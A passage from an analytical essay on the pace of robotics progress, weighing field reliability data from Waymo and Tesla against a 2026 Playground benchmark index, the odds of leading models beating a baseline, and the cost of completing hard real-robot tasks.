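The evidence for a plateau in field reliability is also weak. The closest thing to one in the public record is Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes, which has stayed nearly constant, but Waymo expanded to new cities over the same period. Tesla customers still report increasing distances between critical disengagements. Robot hands have no such public record, so outsiders couldn't detect a plateau in their reliability.

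Scores on robot benchmarks are rising faster than before. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many tests into one index. It also reports the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. On the five benchmarks tracked since January 2025, that share rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% in August 2026, then to 43% by November 2026.

Playground's headline figure is more dramatic but less informative. It is the estimated odds that the leading model will outscore π0 on the same benchmark. These odds doubled every five months for two years, but have doubled every five weeks since September and are now about 100 to 1. A model that is always slightly better than π0 would win every comparison, so odds of 100 to 1 don't mean that the leader is 100 times as capable. The recent trend also rests on very few models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra,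 released eight days apart, together raised the odds about fivefold.

Both new models are general-purpose language models, while specialised robot models have stayed on the slower two-year trend. This fits the roboticists' hope that broad training carries over to physical tasks. But both do far better with robots than their coding and general test scores predict, and Playground suspects that the companies trained them specifically for robot use. If so, the gain comes partly from targeted data, and the index can't separate the effect of that data from the effect of scale.

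On the hardest real-robot tasks that Playground tracks, the best language model succeeds in only one in ten attempts. An attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12 in computing, so each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115, nearly all of it spent on failed attempts. Playground projects that at the recent pace, the best model would succeed in nine in ten attempts within a year, which would bring the cost of a completed task close to that of a single attempt. At the pace of the past two years, it would succeed in about a quarter.

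Results on precision tasks are a reason to be cautious about forecasts in either direction. Playground measured no progress on these tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, which looked like a plateau. Over the next three months, the leading model's odds on them rose 21-fold.
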